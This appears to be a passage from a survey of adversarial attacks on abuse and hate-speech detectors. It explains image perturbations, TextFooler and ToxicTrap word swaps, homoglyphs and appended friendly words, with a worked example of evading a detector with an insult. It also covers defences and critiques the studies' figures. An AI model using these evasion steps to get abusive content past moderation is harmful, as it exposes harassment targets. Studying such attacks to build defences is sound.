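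### Noise and blur without any calculation

A harasser without technical skills can degrade a picture with ordinary editing software. Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine such changes on three meme detectors, using the Facebook, MAMI and HarMeme collections. They scattered black and white pixels over the whole picture or only the caption, blurred the caption, imitated newspaper print, and swapped pixels. They also hid the word "LOVE" in tiny letters, with and without noise. They then used software to extract the captions from the altered memes, as a platform would.

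The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. HarMeme suffered most. Strong pixel swapping lowered macro-F1 there by between 25.4 and 28.2 points, depending on the detector. VisualBERT fell from 75.6 to about 47.4. With 26% hateful memes, a program that flags nothing would get about 42.5, so little of the detector's ability was left. (The paper's abstract mentions a drop of up to 10%, which is close to the worst average over all nine changes.)

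On MAMI, the newsprint pattern lowered the detectors' scores by 6.8 to 14.5 points. The Facebook memes seemed the most resistant, with average losses of 0.8 to 2.2 points, but the detectors had started at only 61 to 64 on those memes, so their scores had less room to fall.

Altering the picture generally did more harm than altering the caption. Hiding "LOVE" changed the results by less than three points and often improved them slightly. Hiding "CARESS" produced the same results. The letters were five pixels high, so the software probably could not read either word. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how added words affect a detector that does read them.

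The tests don't show how many hateful memes would get past a detector, because the researchers also altered harmless memes, and macro-F1 combines missed hateful memes with harmless ones flagged as hateful. They say the altered memes kept their message but don't report testing this with viewers. Strong pixel swapping makes a picture look jittery, which could obscure the insult as well as mislead the classifier.

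Crude changes have also misled commercial services. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, a 2019 study, found that Gaussian noise misled the pornography detectors of Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google. In *UnsafeBench*, such noise had hardly any effect, but Qu and colleagues kept it within 0.01. Brightening the picture did not often mislead the cloud detectors unless the change was large enough to damage the image.

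### Four attacks on five general-purpose networks

*Testing the limits* (Zarras, 2025), the most systematic recent comparison of these methods, attacked five networks that classify handwritten digits, items of clothing and small photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles. It used no abusive images. Besides FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, the study included the Carlini–Wagner attack, which, like DeepFool, looks for a small change that is enough to change the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a quantity that combines the size of the change with a penalty that remains until the network gives the wrong label.

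The table shows clean accuracy and the rise in errors under two of the attacks, in percentage points. Each cell lists results for digits, clothing and objects, in that order.

| Network | Clean accuracy | More errors under FGSM | More errors under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 / 87 / 39 | 68 / 54 / 24 | 11 / 32 / 12 |
| LeNet | 91 / 82 / 48 | 11 / 43 / 29 | 6 / 28 / 18 |
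| Simple convolutional | 96 / 89 / 61 | 84 / 64 / 43 | 86 / 78 / 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 84 / 18 | 8 / 65 / 3 | 17 / 75 / 5 |
| VGG11 | 96 / 87 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 31 | 2 / 13 / 15 |

High accuracy on clean images did not protect a network from attack. The simple convolutional network was the most accurate on all three collections and lost the most accuracy under Carlini–Wagner. A single collection is also not enough to rank the networks by resistance. Zarras calls VGG11 the most resistant to FGSM, which is right for digits, but on clothing it lost more than LeNet or the fully connected network. MobileNetV2 lost only three points on objects because its accuracy was only 18% before the attack, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

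According to Zarras, DeepFool caused the most severe and consistent damage, PGD was effective but less reliable, and Carlini–Wagner was the least consistent. The attacks' settings explain much of this difference. FGSM had a budget of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is easy to see. PGD had a budget of 0.1, but its 40 steps of 0.001 could move a value by at most 0.04 from its starting point, so it could not use the full budget. Carlini–Wagner had only ten iterations, while DeepFool had up to 100 and no limit on the size of the change, so DeepFool could usually continue until the label changed.

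DeepFool's design therefore almost guarantees a high success rate, so the size of its changes would be more informative. Zarras reports that these changes were more visible than those of the other attacks, which is unexpected for a method designed to keep them small, but none of the study's metrics measures their size. The study acknowledges that fixed settings may have weakened some attacks. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for testing classifiers, argues more generally that an attack's strength depends heavily on its parameters, which papers rarely specify.

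*UnsafeBench* gave FGSM and PGD the same budget, and PGD was clearly stronger against every conventional classifier. That comparison is a better guide for testing an abuse classifier than Zarras's results, which show that a network's design affects its resistance but can't be used to predict how a particular detector of harassment images would do.

### Shrinking and compressing the picture

A platform processes every picture before classifying it, and some of this processing interferes with the attack. When software shrinks a photograph from 1,200 by 900 pixels to 224 by 224, it averages about 20 original pixels into each new one. If the attacker has changed each original pixel by 2.5 brightness levels, and the directions of neighbouring changes are unrelated, the changes largely cancel and the average moves by only about half a level.

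But an attacker who knows how the platform resizes pictures can include that step in the gradient calculation. All 20 pixels then move in the same direction, so their average moves by the full 2.5 levels. Zarras notes that a white-box attacker must copy such preparation steps exactly to get the correct gradient. So resizing mainly hampers an attacker who has the network but not the software around it.

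JPEG recompression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least. For example, if the strength of one fine pattern is stored in steps of 20 and an attacker has raised it from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change disappears. Many adversarial changes are fine patterns that vary sharply from one pixel to the next, so compression can remove much of them.

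Smoother or larger changes survive. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which blocks a simple gradient calculation, but an attacker can replace rounding with a smooth approximation. Zarras mentions a 2024 study by Villegas-Ch and colleagues that proposed compression and Gaussian blurring as defences on general image collections.

Both measures have a drawback for meme detectors. Blurring the captions, one of the changes in *HateProof*, lowered the detectors' scores on HarMeme by 5 to 10 points. A platform that blurs whole pictures to remove adversarial noise could harm its own text recognition in the same way. It could avoid this by reading the caption from the original and blurring only the copy for the image network.

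### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on attacked images with their original labels. For each batch, the program alters the images by running FGSM or PGD on the current model, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

In the three-value classifier example, FGSM turned the abusive image into (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), with a total of −0.02. One training step on this image, with the label "abusive" and a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights to about (0.62, −0.37, 0.22) and lowers the subtracted amount from 0.1 to about 0.05. The attacked image's total rises to about 0.06, so the classifier flags it again, and repeating FGSM with the same budget no longer works.

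The step also raises the totals of harmless images. One with the values (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) goes from −0.08 to just above zero, which makes it a false positive. Training on harmless images pushes their totals back down, so training has to find parameters that work for both harmless and attacked images. If it can't, the developer must accept more errors on ordinary pictures in exchange for resistance to attack. The method also takes much more computation, because PGD with 40 steps requires 40 extra gradient calculations for each image.

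Training a network on adversarial examples can make it more robust, but the protection depends on the attack used in training. *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021) reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made networks substantially more robust by training them for a few more rounds on DeepFool examples. *Security Consideration For Deep Learning-Based Image Forensics* (2018) added only FGSM examples to the training data of a network that detects manipulated photographs. The network's accuracy on FGSM images rose from less than 10% to at least 93.6%, but its resistance to a different gradient attack improved less.

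Aggarwal and colleagues tried a variant on the meme detector UNITER, adding small disturbances to the features it calculates from picture and caption rather than to the pixels. They combined this with training the model to represent a meme and an altered copy of it similarly. The copies had noise, blur, different colours or misspelt captions. Colour changes occurred only in training, not among the nine attacks.

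On HarMeme, the combination recovered about 5 of the points lost to strong pixel swapping, but the detector remained nearly 24 points below its normal level. On MAMI, it made results worse on average. On the Facebook memes, it raised macro-F1 by 2.5 points on average. The largest gain, 6.4 points, was for memes with the hidden "LOVE", which had lowered the undefended detector's score by only 0.1 points. Most of that gain must therefore come from generally better classification rather than resistance to the attack.

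Some datasets for training unsafe-image filters now include adversarially perturbed images from the start. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a collection of AI-generated images showing racism, gender discrimination, nudity and violence, where perturbed examples make up 4% of the unsafe material.

The lowest attack success rates for unsafe images come from a model without adversarial training. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their own labelled images, both real and AI-generated. With the same budget as before, FGSM then fooled it 4.0% of the time, PGD 7.4% and DeepFool 6.4%. On a separate set of AI-generated images, the rates were 8.8%, 11.4% and 11.6%. Before fine-tuning, the attacks fooled LLaVA in 21.6 to 54.2% of cases, depending on the method and the images.

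These results need confirmation, because there is no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to make a model resistant to attacks. The fine-tuned model answers in a fixed format that names a category, and the attack may just be worse at producing an answer in that format. Qu and colleagues reused their earlier set-up and report no attack designed for the new model. *RoBIC* notes that researchers in this field usually propose a defence and others then adapt their attacks to it.

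## Word substitution: TextFooler and related attacks on text classifiers

An attacker who knows an image classifier's gradient can shift 150,528 pixel values by amounts too small to see. This does not work on words, because a platform accepts only text. The attacker can calculate a gradient for a word's vector, but the altered vector has to belong to a real word. Suppose "clown" has the vector (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest other word, "jester", has (0.5, 0.6). A gradient step that moves each number by 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.3), which is still closest to "clown", so rounding to a real word undoes the attack. To reach "jester", the attacker has to move each number by 0.4, and the gradient may no longer predict how the score changes over that distance.

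Readers also notice a changed word. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable, whereas two different images can be. Attackers therefore can't use a budget like ε for text and try to preserve the meaning instead. They also can't calculate the best change to every word at once. With 50 possible replacements for each of ten words, a comment has about 10¹⁷ versions, so the attacker has to search, usually one word at a time.

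### TextFooler step by step

Many word attacks follow TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The attack is black-box, but it needs the classifier's score as well as its label.

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters by deleting it and querying the classifier again. Let X be the text, Y its current label, F_Y(X) the score for that label and X∖w the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is

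I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to Ȳ, the rise in the score for the new label counts too:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

TextFooler sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would ruin the grammar. For the most important remaining word, it collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, choosing the words whose vectors are most similar to that word's vector. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7.

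Each candidate must then be the same part of speech as the original word and keep the whole sentence similar enough after the swap. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, measures this similarity by turning both sentences into vectors and comparing them. According to the paper's text, the program compares the new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares the new sentence with the version altered so far. If the program follows the pseudocode, several small shifts in meaning could add up without failing the check.

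If any of the remaining candidates changes the label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most, if any does, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words. The search is greedy, so it never goes back to change an earlier choice.

For example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might give "Sam, you are a total clown" an abuse score of 0.86. Deleting "clown" lowers that score by 0.66, to 0.20, and changes the label. Because the label changes, the importance of "clown" also includes the rise in the "harmless" score from 0.14 to 0.80, which gives 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.32. Deleting "total" lowers the abuse score to 0.80 and deleting "Sam" lowers it to 0.84. Neither deletion changes the label, so their importances are only the drops in the abuse score, 0.06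 and 0.02.

The program starts with "clown". Its candidates are "buffoon", "joker", "jester" and "clownish", but it drops "clownish" because it is an adjective. The comment scores 0.83 with "buffoon", 0.64 with "joker" and 0.57 with "jester". None of these is below 0.5, so the program keeps "jester" and moves on to "total". Replacing it with "complete" gives 0.48, and "full" gives 0.45. Both change the label, and the program chooses "complete" because it keeps the sentence more similar to the original, although "full" lowers the score further. The result, "Sam, you are a complete jester", took 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

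Jin and colleagues ran the attack on a BERT model that classifies short film reviews as positive or negative. The model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 16.7% of the words changed and 166 queries per review. When they replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so the attack depends heavily on the ranking. In longer texts, the attack needs to change a smaller share of the words but makes more queries. On full-length IMDb reviews, it changed 6.1% of the words and took 1,134 queries.

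### Cyberbullying detectors for Instagram, Twitter and Vine

In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues (2026) tested a word-substitution attack modelled on TextFooler and a character-swapping attack. They used 2,218 Instagram sessions (678 bullying), 970 Vine sessions (304 bullying) and 19,994 tweets (3,845 bullying).

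The word attack ranks words by deleting or masking them, then tries synonyms from Word2Vec, a standard set of word vectors. Juarez and colleagues describe no part-of-speech filter or check on the whole sentence. The character attack replaces letters with homoglyphs, which are characters that look like them. It scores each word by its own effect on the prediction and its interaction with the words around it. It starts with the highest-scoring word, tries homoglyphs for each letter, and keeps those that change the label or lower the classifier's confidence most.

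The table shows eight of the 23 combinations of classifier and text representation. TF-IDF counts words and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts, and the character version counts short strings of letters instead. The GRU and the LSTM are neural networks that read a text word by word, and CyberBERT is a BERT model fine-tuned to detect cyberbullying. Each cell lists the values for Instagram, Twitter and Vine, in that order.

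| Classifier | F1 before attack | Word attack, success | Word attack, queries | Homoglyph attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.68 / 0.50 / 0.65 | 88 / 87 / 88% | 2,568 / 55 / 985 | 8 / 42 / 39% |
| LSTM, Word2Vec | 0.34 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 73 / 59 / 64% | 545 / 84 / 273 | not tested |
| Support vector machine, character TF-IDF | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.63 | 82 / 62 / 63% | 1,471 / 90 / 538 | 13 / 28 / 24% |
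| XGBoost (decision trees), TF-IDF | 0.73 / 0.76 / 0.60 | 41 / 38 / 57% | 4,561 / 155 / 987 | 7 / 19 / 16% |
| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 0.62 / 0.48 / 0.60 | 49 / 49 / 35% | 276 / 160 / 838 | 44 / 32 / 16% |
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 0.65 / 0.44 / 0.53 | 3 / 28 / 15% | 2,030 / 163 / 860 | 1 / 19 / 8% |
| Nearest neighbours, TF-IDF of word pairs | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.56 | 6 / 16 / 25% | 1,341 / 78 / 533 | 2 / 49 / 12% |
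| CyberBERT | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.74 | 12 / 15 / 10% | 1,750 / 142 / 990 | not tested / 10 / 8% |

Character attacks succeeded 49% of the time against nearest neighbours on Twitter, although the abstract gives their highest success rate as 44%, the figure for naive Bayes on Instagram. The 78.92% that the text reports as CyberBERT's F1 on Twitter must be its recall, because the table lists a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.79.

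CyberBERT combined good detection with low attack success. The random forests also resisted the word attack well on Instagram (1 to 4% success, depending on the text representation) and Vine (9 to 18%), but less well on Twitter (25 to 34%). Only 1% of the word attacks on Instagram fooled a nearest-neighbour model that used plain word counts, but this resistance was of little use because the model's recall there was 31%, so harassers could usually evade it without an attack.

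Juarez and colleagues report no homoglyph results for the LSTM or for CyberBERT on Instagram. They considered the attack inapplicable because every homoglyph turned the word into an unknown token. These models may still be vulnerable, since replacing "clown" with an unknown token removes the insult from the classifier's input.

The Instagram and Vine results are also hard to apply to a real harasser. An Instagram session in this collection averages 590 words by many people. The algorithm as described is not limited to one person's comments, whereas a harasser can edit only their own. The number of queries is another obstacle, since the attack on one support vector machine took 10,226 on Instagram, while the word attack on tweets took 43 to 170, depending on the classifier.

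The success rates also combine two aims, getting bullying past the classifier and making it flag harmless text, and one may be much easier than the other. Jin and colleagues easily made a classifier label real news as fake but had much more trouble making it label fake news as real.

### ToxicTrap: better searches and more replacements

ToxicTrap, an attack developed at Amazon Web Services, aims only to get toxic text labelled benign. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues used it against three classifiers. Two used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the Jigsaw comments. One labelled each comment toxic or benign, and the other could assign several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". The third used HateBERT to sort tweets into benign, offensive and hateful. An attack on the multi-label classifier succeeds only if the classifier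 drops every toxic label and labels the comment benign.

The recommended version of ToxicTrap ranks words by replacing each with an unknown token instead of deleting it. It then tries the 20 nearest words and small character edits, and applies the same kinds of checks as TextFooler. Among toxic comments that each classifier had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on 99.3% for the first classifier, 98.8% for the second and 72.2% for the third, with 48 to 49 queries on average. The first classifier had caught 59.8% of the toxic comments before the attack, so its recall fell to about 0.4%.

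Bespalov and colleagues also compared search methods. Beam search, which pursues several partly altered versions where greedy search keeps only the best one, raised success on the tweets from 72.2% to 90.1% but needed 442 queries instead of 48. Greedy search had therefore missed many successful combinations, much as a single FGSM step can miss what PGD finds. Genetic search, which repeatedly mixes and alters a population of candidate texts, took even more queries and did worse than greedy search on the Jigsaw comments. An attacker who knows the model can rank words by their gradients. On the first classifier, this almost halved the number of queries to 27 and barely reduced success.

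The next table shows how often the attack succeeded with word replacements alone.

| Source of the replacements | Jigsaw, toxic or benign | Jigsaw, several labels | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest word vectors | 86.0% | 84.3% | 33.7% |
| 20 nearest word vectors | 96.8% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| 50 nearest word vectors | 98.4% | 97.9% | 70.0% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | 89.6% | 87.7% | 56.7% |
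| 20 suggestions from BERT | 93.3% | 92.7% | 65.2% |

Character edits added only about 3 points to the result for 20 neighbours on the Jigsaw comments and about 6 on the tweets, so synonyms accounted for most of the effect.

These results cast doubt on CyberBERT's apparent resistance. CyberBERT uses DistilBERT's tokenizer, like the two Jigsaw classifiers, yet the word attack of Juarez and colleagues succeeded against it only 10 to 15% of the time. They set a threshold of 0.1 for accepting swaps that don't immediately change the label, which could have stopped small reductions in the score from adding up. CyberBERT also processes at most 30 tokens. If it truncates longer texts, as such models normally do, it processes about a twentieth of an average Instagram session, and swaps in the rest have no effect. The token limit cannot explain the 15% success rate on Twitter, where texts average 13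 words. The classifiers' training data also differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but a stronger search might well defeat CyberBERT.

### Replacements from deleted tweets

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, argue that normal synonym replacement works poorly for insults because it tends to pick less offensive words. They instead looked for replacements in posts that had apparently already evaded a classifier. From 13 million deleted tweets, they removed those that existing classifiers labelled offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include abuse that users or moderators had reported, although some must have been deleted for other reasons.

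They continued training a set of word vectors on these tweets, which moved evasive spellings and slang closer to the words they stand for. On average, the first of an offensive word's 20 nearest neighbours to get past Perspective ranked 11th before this training and third afterwards. For example, the misspelling "dispicable" moved from third to first among the neighbours of "despicable".

The attacker in this study prepares each tweet on a surrogate classifier. Accuracy here means recall, the share of offensive tweets that the classifier detects. The table gives averages over the surrogates for the attack with the retrained vectors. The tweets in OLID were labelled by hand, while the labels in the larger SOLID come mostly from other classifiers.

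| Classifier | OLID, before | OLID, average drop | SOLID, before | SOLID, average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61% | 26 points | 96% | 44 points |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69% | 37 points | 93% | 54 points |
| MIDAS (three networks that vote) | 66% | 29 points | 99% | 43 points |
| Perspective | 68% | 27 points | 97% | 43 points |

NULI and vradivchev are both BERT models, but vradivchev lost 11 points more than NULI on OLID. Rusert and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the two models' text is prepared. NULI turns emojis into words, which adds context, while vradivchev removes common function words. The offensive words, which the attack replaces, then make up a larger share of vradivchev's input.

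The attack was less blind than its set-up suggests, because all the tested classifiers except Perspective had helped to filter the deleted tweets, so the attacker's vectors contained some information about them. Perspective is therefore the cleaner test, and being left out of the filtering did not protect it. Its recall on OLID dropped by an average of 27 points with the retrained vectors and 29 with the ordinary ones. The special vocabulary evidently mattered more for keeping the tweets offensive than for fooling Perspective.

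### Is the altered text still abusive?

If a word swap removes the insult, a classifier that labels the new text harmless has made no mistake. In one example from Juarez and colleagues, a tweet calls the American president by a crude abbreviation. The attack replaces the abbreviation with "controversial", which leaves a political opinion, and the classifier stops flagging the tweet. In another example, "get a life" becomes "get a purpose", but the tweet still tells someone to go to hell, so this is a real evasion.

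The word vectors cause some of these failures. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so an antonym can be a close neighbour. For example, "kind" and "cruel" both fit into "My sister is so … to me". TextFooler and ToxicTrap use counter-fitted vectors, which Morris and colleagues describe as pushing synonyms together and antonyms apart, while Juarez and colleagues used plain Word2Vec. A close neighbour can also be an unrelated word, which is no better a substitute than an antonym. *SWE2* (2024), a paper about a hate-speech detector, reports that the nearest neighbour of "limey", an insulting word for a British person, was "yeasty".

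Replacements that fit the sentence can also change whether it is abusive. Bespalov and colleagues attacked a tweet that called someone by a slur for disabled people. BERT's suggestions changed the slur to "child", while counter-fitted vectors changed it to "moron", which keeps the insult. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) shows the opposite error, in which an attack using BERT's suggestions made a friendly sentence hateful by replacing "black people" with a slur.

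*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) presents replacing a sexist insult with "knuckleheads" as a successful evasion that preserves the text's meaning. The new word is still rude but no longer refers to sex, so a hate-speech classifier that changes its label to "non-hate" may be right, though a cyberbullying classifier should still flag the text.

Human ratings of TextFooler depend heavily on the question asked. Jin and colleagues asked people whether the original and altered film reviews were similar, and the average rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler scored 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". In one review, it had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". Morris and colleagues explain that people may call two texts similar just because few words differ.

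They then tightened the checks until people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from 0.5, the value in their version of TextFooler, to 0.9, required 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. In the example with Sam, a limit of 0.5 might admit "comedian". If that lowered the score to 0.41, the program would stop after this one swap and return "Sam, you are a total comedian", which could be praise.

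In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people single word swaps with a few words of context and asked whether the meaning stayed the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps received an average rating above "somewhat agree". An attack with several swaps preserves the meaning only if every swap does. If each swap has a 24% chance, two have about a 6% chance and three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues average over the number of swaps in real attacks and estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning. Their estimates for three similar attacks range from about 1% to slightly below 4%.

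The estimate assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If some texts are easier to rephrase, good swaps are concentrated in those texts and the true share is higher than the estimate. Hauser and colleagues expect it to be lower, because people become less willing to accept a text the more changes it contains.

These studies used news and reviews, and they set a stricter standard for meaning and grammar than a harasser needs to meet. "Sam, you are a complete jester" doesn't mean quite the same as the original, but Sam would still take it as an insult. Grammatical mistakes also don't stand out much in a comment section. The relevant test is whether the altered text still attacks the same target.

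Two studies come closer to that test. Rusert and colleagues showed crowd workers 50 altered tweets next to the originals. By majority vote, 31 conveyed the same meaning, 17 partly did and two did not. The 17 include a tweet in which "shameless pig" became "self-promotion baboon", so a partial change of meaning can leave the abuse intact. In *HateBench* (2025), which attacked detectors with hate speech written by language models, annotators checked whether the altered text was still hateful and still targeted the same group. For every attack except paraphrasing, between 71.4% and 100% of the texts passed.

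The objection therefore reduces the published success rates without refuting them. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 of 100 comments and 71% of those 90 are still abusive, its real success rate is about 64%. Neither Juarez and colleagues nor Bespalov and colleagues report human ratings of their altered texts, so GRU's 88% and ToxicTrap's 99% cannot be corrected this way.

Language models may reduce the problem because they can rewrite whole sentences. A rewritten insult reads more naturally, but someone still has to check that it is an insult. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* lists an attack of this kind that gave a model a few examples to imitate and succeeded 90.7% of the time against HateBERT. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to attack classifiers that are themselves language models, and names hate-speech detection as one of the uses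 at risk.

### Training on altered texts

Developers can use adversarial training for text too, but a word-substitution attack needs dozens or hundreds of queries to the classifier per text. Researchers therefore usually generate the altered texts once, instead of for every batch, and then retrain the classifier on them.

In early tests on film reviews, training on adversarial examples made classifiers little or no more robust. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's successful examples to BERT's training data and attacked the new model. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words the attack had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,382 TextFooler examples on the same collection of reviews and found no significant gain in robustness.

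Bespalov and colleagues had far more success with toxic text. They trained each classifier on ordinary data, attacked it, added the altered texts to the training data and trained again. For the tweets, they also trained a version on examples from five other attacks, including an adapted TextFooler, and tested it with ToxicTrap. The table gives F1 on ordinary texts, averaged over the classes or labels.

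| Classifier | Altered texts in training | ToxicTrap success | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic or benign | none | 99.3% | 0.823 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | none | 98.8% | 0.587 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 71.7% | 0.594 |
| Tweets | none | 72.2% | 0.730 |
| | from ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 0.738 |
| | from five other attacks | 6.1% | 0.685 |

Tweets are often offensive because of a few words, so the model may only have to learn a limited set of replacements. Film critics can express disapproval in many more ways, which might explain why the method had so little effect on film reviews.

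Training on five attacks gave the best protection, but average recall over the three classes fell from 71.0% to 64.1% on ordinary tweets. The success rate does not reflect this loss, because it leaves out toxic tweets that the model misses without an attack. The five attacks use many of the same tools as ToxicTrap, such as counter-fitted word vectors, swapped letters and homoglyphs, although Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap an unseen attack for this model. Whole-sentence rewriting by a language model would be a harder test.

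The effect on clean texts also depends on the data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, with one altered text for every three clean ones. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that often express hate indirectly, accuracy on attacked texts rose by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa. On the Jigsaw comments, the same training lowered accuracy on clean texts by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how words influence each other, worked at least as well on the Jigsaw comments and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

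Hauser and colleagues train the classifier without running the attack, by replacing important words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. To classify a text, they make eight copies, randomly replace 40% of the words other than function words in each, and add up the classifier's outputs. This usually defeats attacks that depend on a few exact words. On news articles, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% with the training alone and to 3.9% with both steps, while accuracy on unaltered articles fell by less than a percentage point.

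They did not test the method on abuse, where it could backfire. "Sam, you are a total clown" has only three words to replace, and a copy that replaces "clown" with "comedian" loses the insult before the classifier sees it. A platform could instead regularly retrain its classifier on posts that it missed but moderators removed, as Rusert and colleagues suggest. Moderators have already judged these posts to be abusive, and the posts show which substitutions harassers are using.

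## Misspellings, look-alike characters and added text

Replacing "clown" with "jester" may weaken the insult. A harasser can avoid this by misspelling the word instead, since the target will still read "clwon" as "clown". The harasser can also leave the insult unchanged and surround it with harmless words.

BERT's tokenizer splits a word that isn't in its vocabulary from left to right, taking the longest fragment that fits each time. If the vocabulary contains "clown", "cl" and "won", then "clown" stays one token, while the misspelling "clwon" becomes "cl" and "won". Suppose a classifier adds up one number per token and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. In "Sam, you are a total clown", the word "clown" contributes 2.6 and everything else −0.8, so the total is 1.8 and the score is 0.86. If "cl" and "won" together contribute only 0.3, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38.

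A transformer also uses the surrounding words, such as "you are a total", which often precedes an insult. It can learn that "cl" followed by "won" means "clown", but only if similar misspellings occur often enough in its training data. Look-alike letters can also hide the insult from the tokenizer, though in Juarez and colleagues' tests they usually fooled the detectors less often than synonyms did.

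### Early attacks on Perspective

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini and colleagues lowered Perspective's scores for toxic comments by misspelling the insulting words. They also put "not" in front of the insults, which made the comments much less offensive, but the scores stayed high. Alexiou and Mertoguno report in *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) that Google's project page advised against using the software for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

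In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl and colleagues attacked several kinds of neural network with typing errors, changes to word boundaries (as in "totalclown") and extra harmless words. Alexiou and Mertoguno note that adding "love" worked best, because the word counted as a sign of harmless text in every dataset. Aggarwal and colleagues later hid the same word in memes.

*TextBugger* (2018) automated the choice of how to alter a word. For each important word, the program tries several character edits and a swap for a similar word, then keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's score most. Its targets included Perspective and other commercial toxicity services.

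Perspective has changed a lot since these tests, including by switching to reading text as bytes. Jigsaw will keep it running until the end of 2026, but stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another service. After it closes, nobody will be able to repeat these tests on Perspective.

### Friendly words after the insult

Added text can lower a message's score without changing the insult, because the classifier scores the message as a whole. A simple classifier might average the contributions of all the words, subtract 1 and convert the result into a score. In "Sam, you are a total clown", the word "clown" contributes 12 and the other five words contribute 0. The average is 2, which gives a score of 0.73. Adding six neutral words after the insult halves the average and lowers the score to 0.50. Adding six friendly words instead,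 such as "sunshine", each contributing −2, lowers it to 0.27.

A transformer does more than take an average, but it is usually trained on one label per comment. Such training does little to make it distinguish the part of a comment that addresses Sam from the part that addresses only the software.

In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) tested 14 freely available models by appending up to nine friendly words to "I hate you", or to a slightly ruder version if the model did not flag the original. Nine words were enough to get the phrase past almost every model. One BERT model's score fell from 0.951 to 0.303, and that of ELECTRA, a related model, fell from 0.898 to 0.072. Another model still flagged the phrase after 252 words. Whole sentences worked faster. A single friendly sentence lowered one model's score from 0.962 to 0.001.

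The commercial services held up better. With 16 friendly words added, the older of two versions of OpenAI's moderation service gave a score of 0.265, but the newer one gave 0.716. Perspective's score was 0.899 with one added word and 0.853 with 16, still above the 0.8 at which Coral's plugin rejects a comment. Berezin and colleagues call Perspective vulnerable, but these figures don't support that. When they mixed languages, Perspective returned an error, so the outcome would depend on what a website does with comments that Perspective cannot score.

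They also tested seven languages besides English and report success in all of them. However, two columns in the paper's main table appear to be mislabeled. The "French" figures match a Spanish model's in the appendix, and the "Turkish" figures match a Russian model's. According to the appendix, the Turkish model's score only fell from 0.977 to 0.622, so it still flagged the phrase after nine words. The French model's score fell below 0.5 after seven words but was back at 0.511 after nine. The attack clearly worked in the other five languages.

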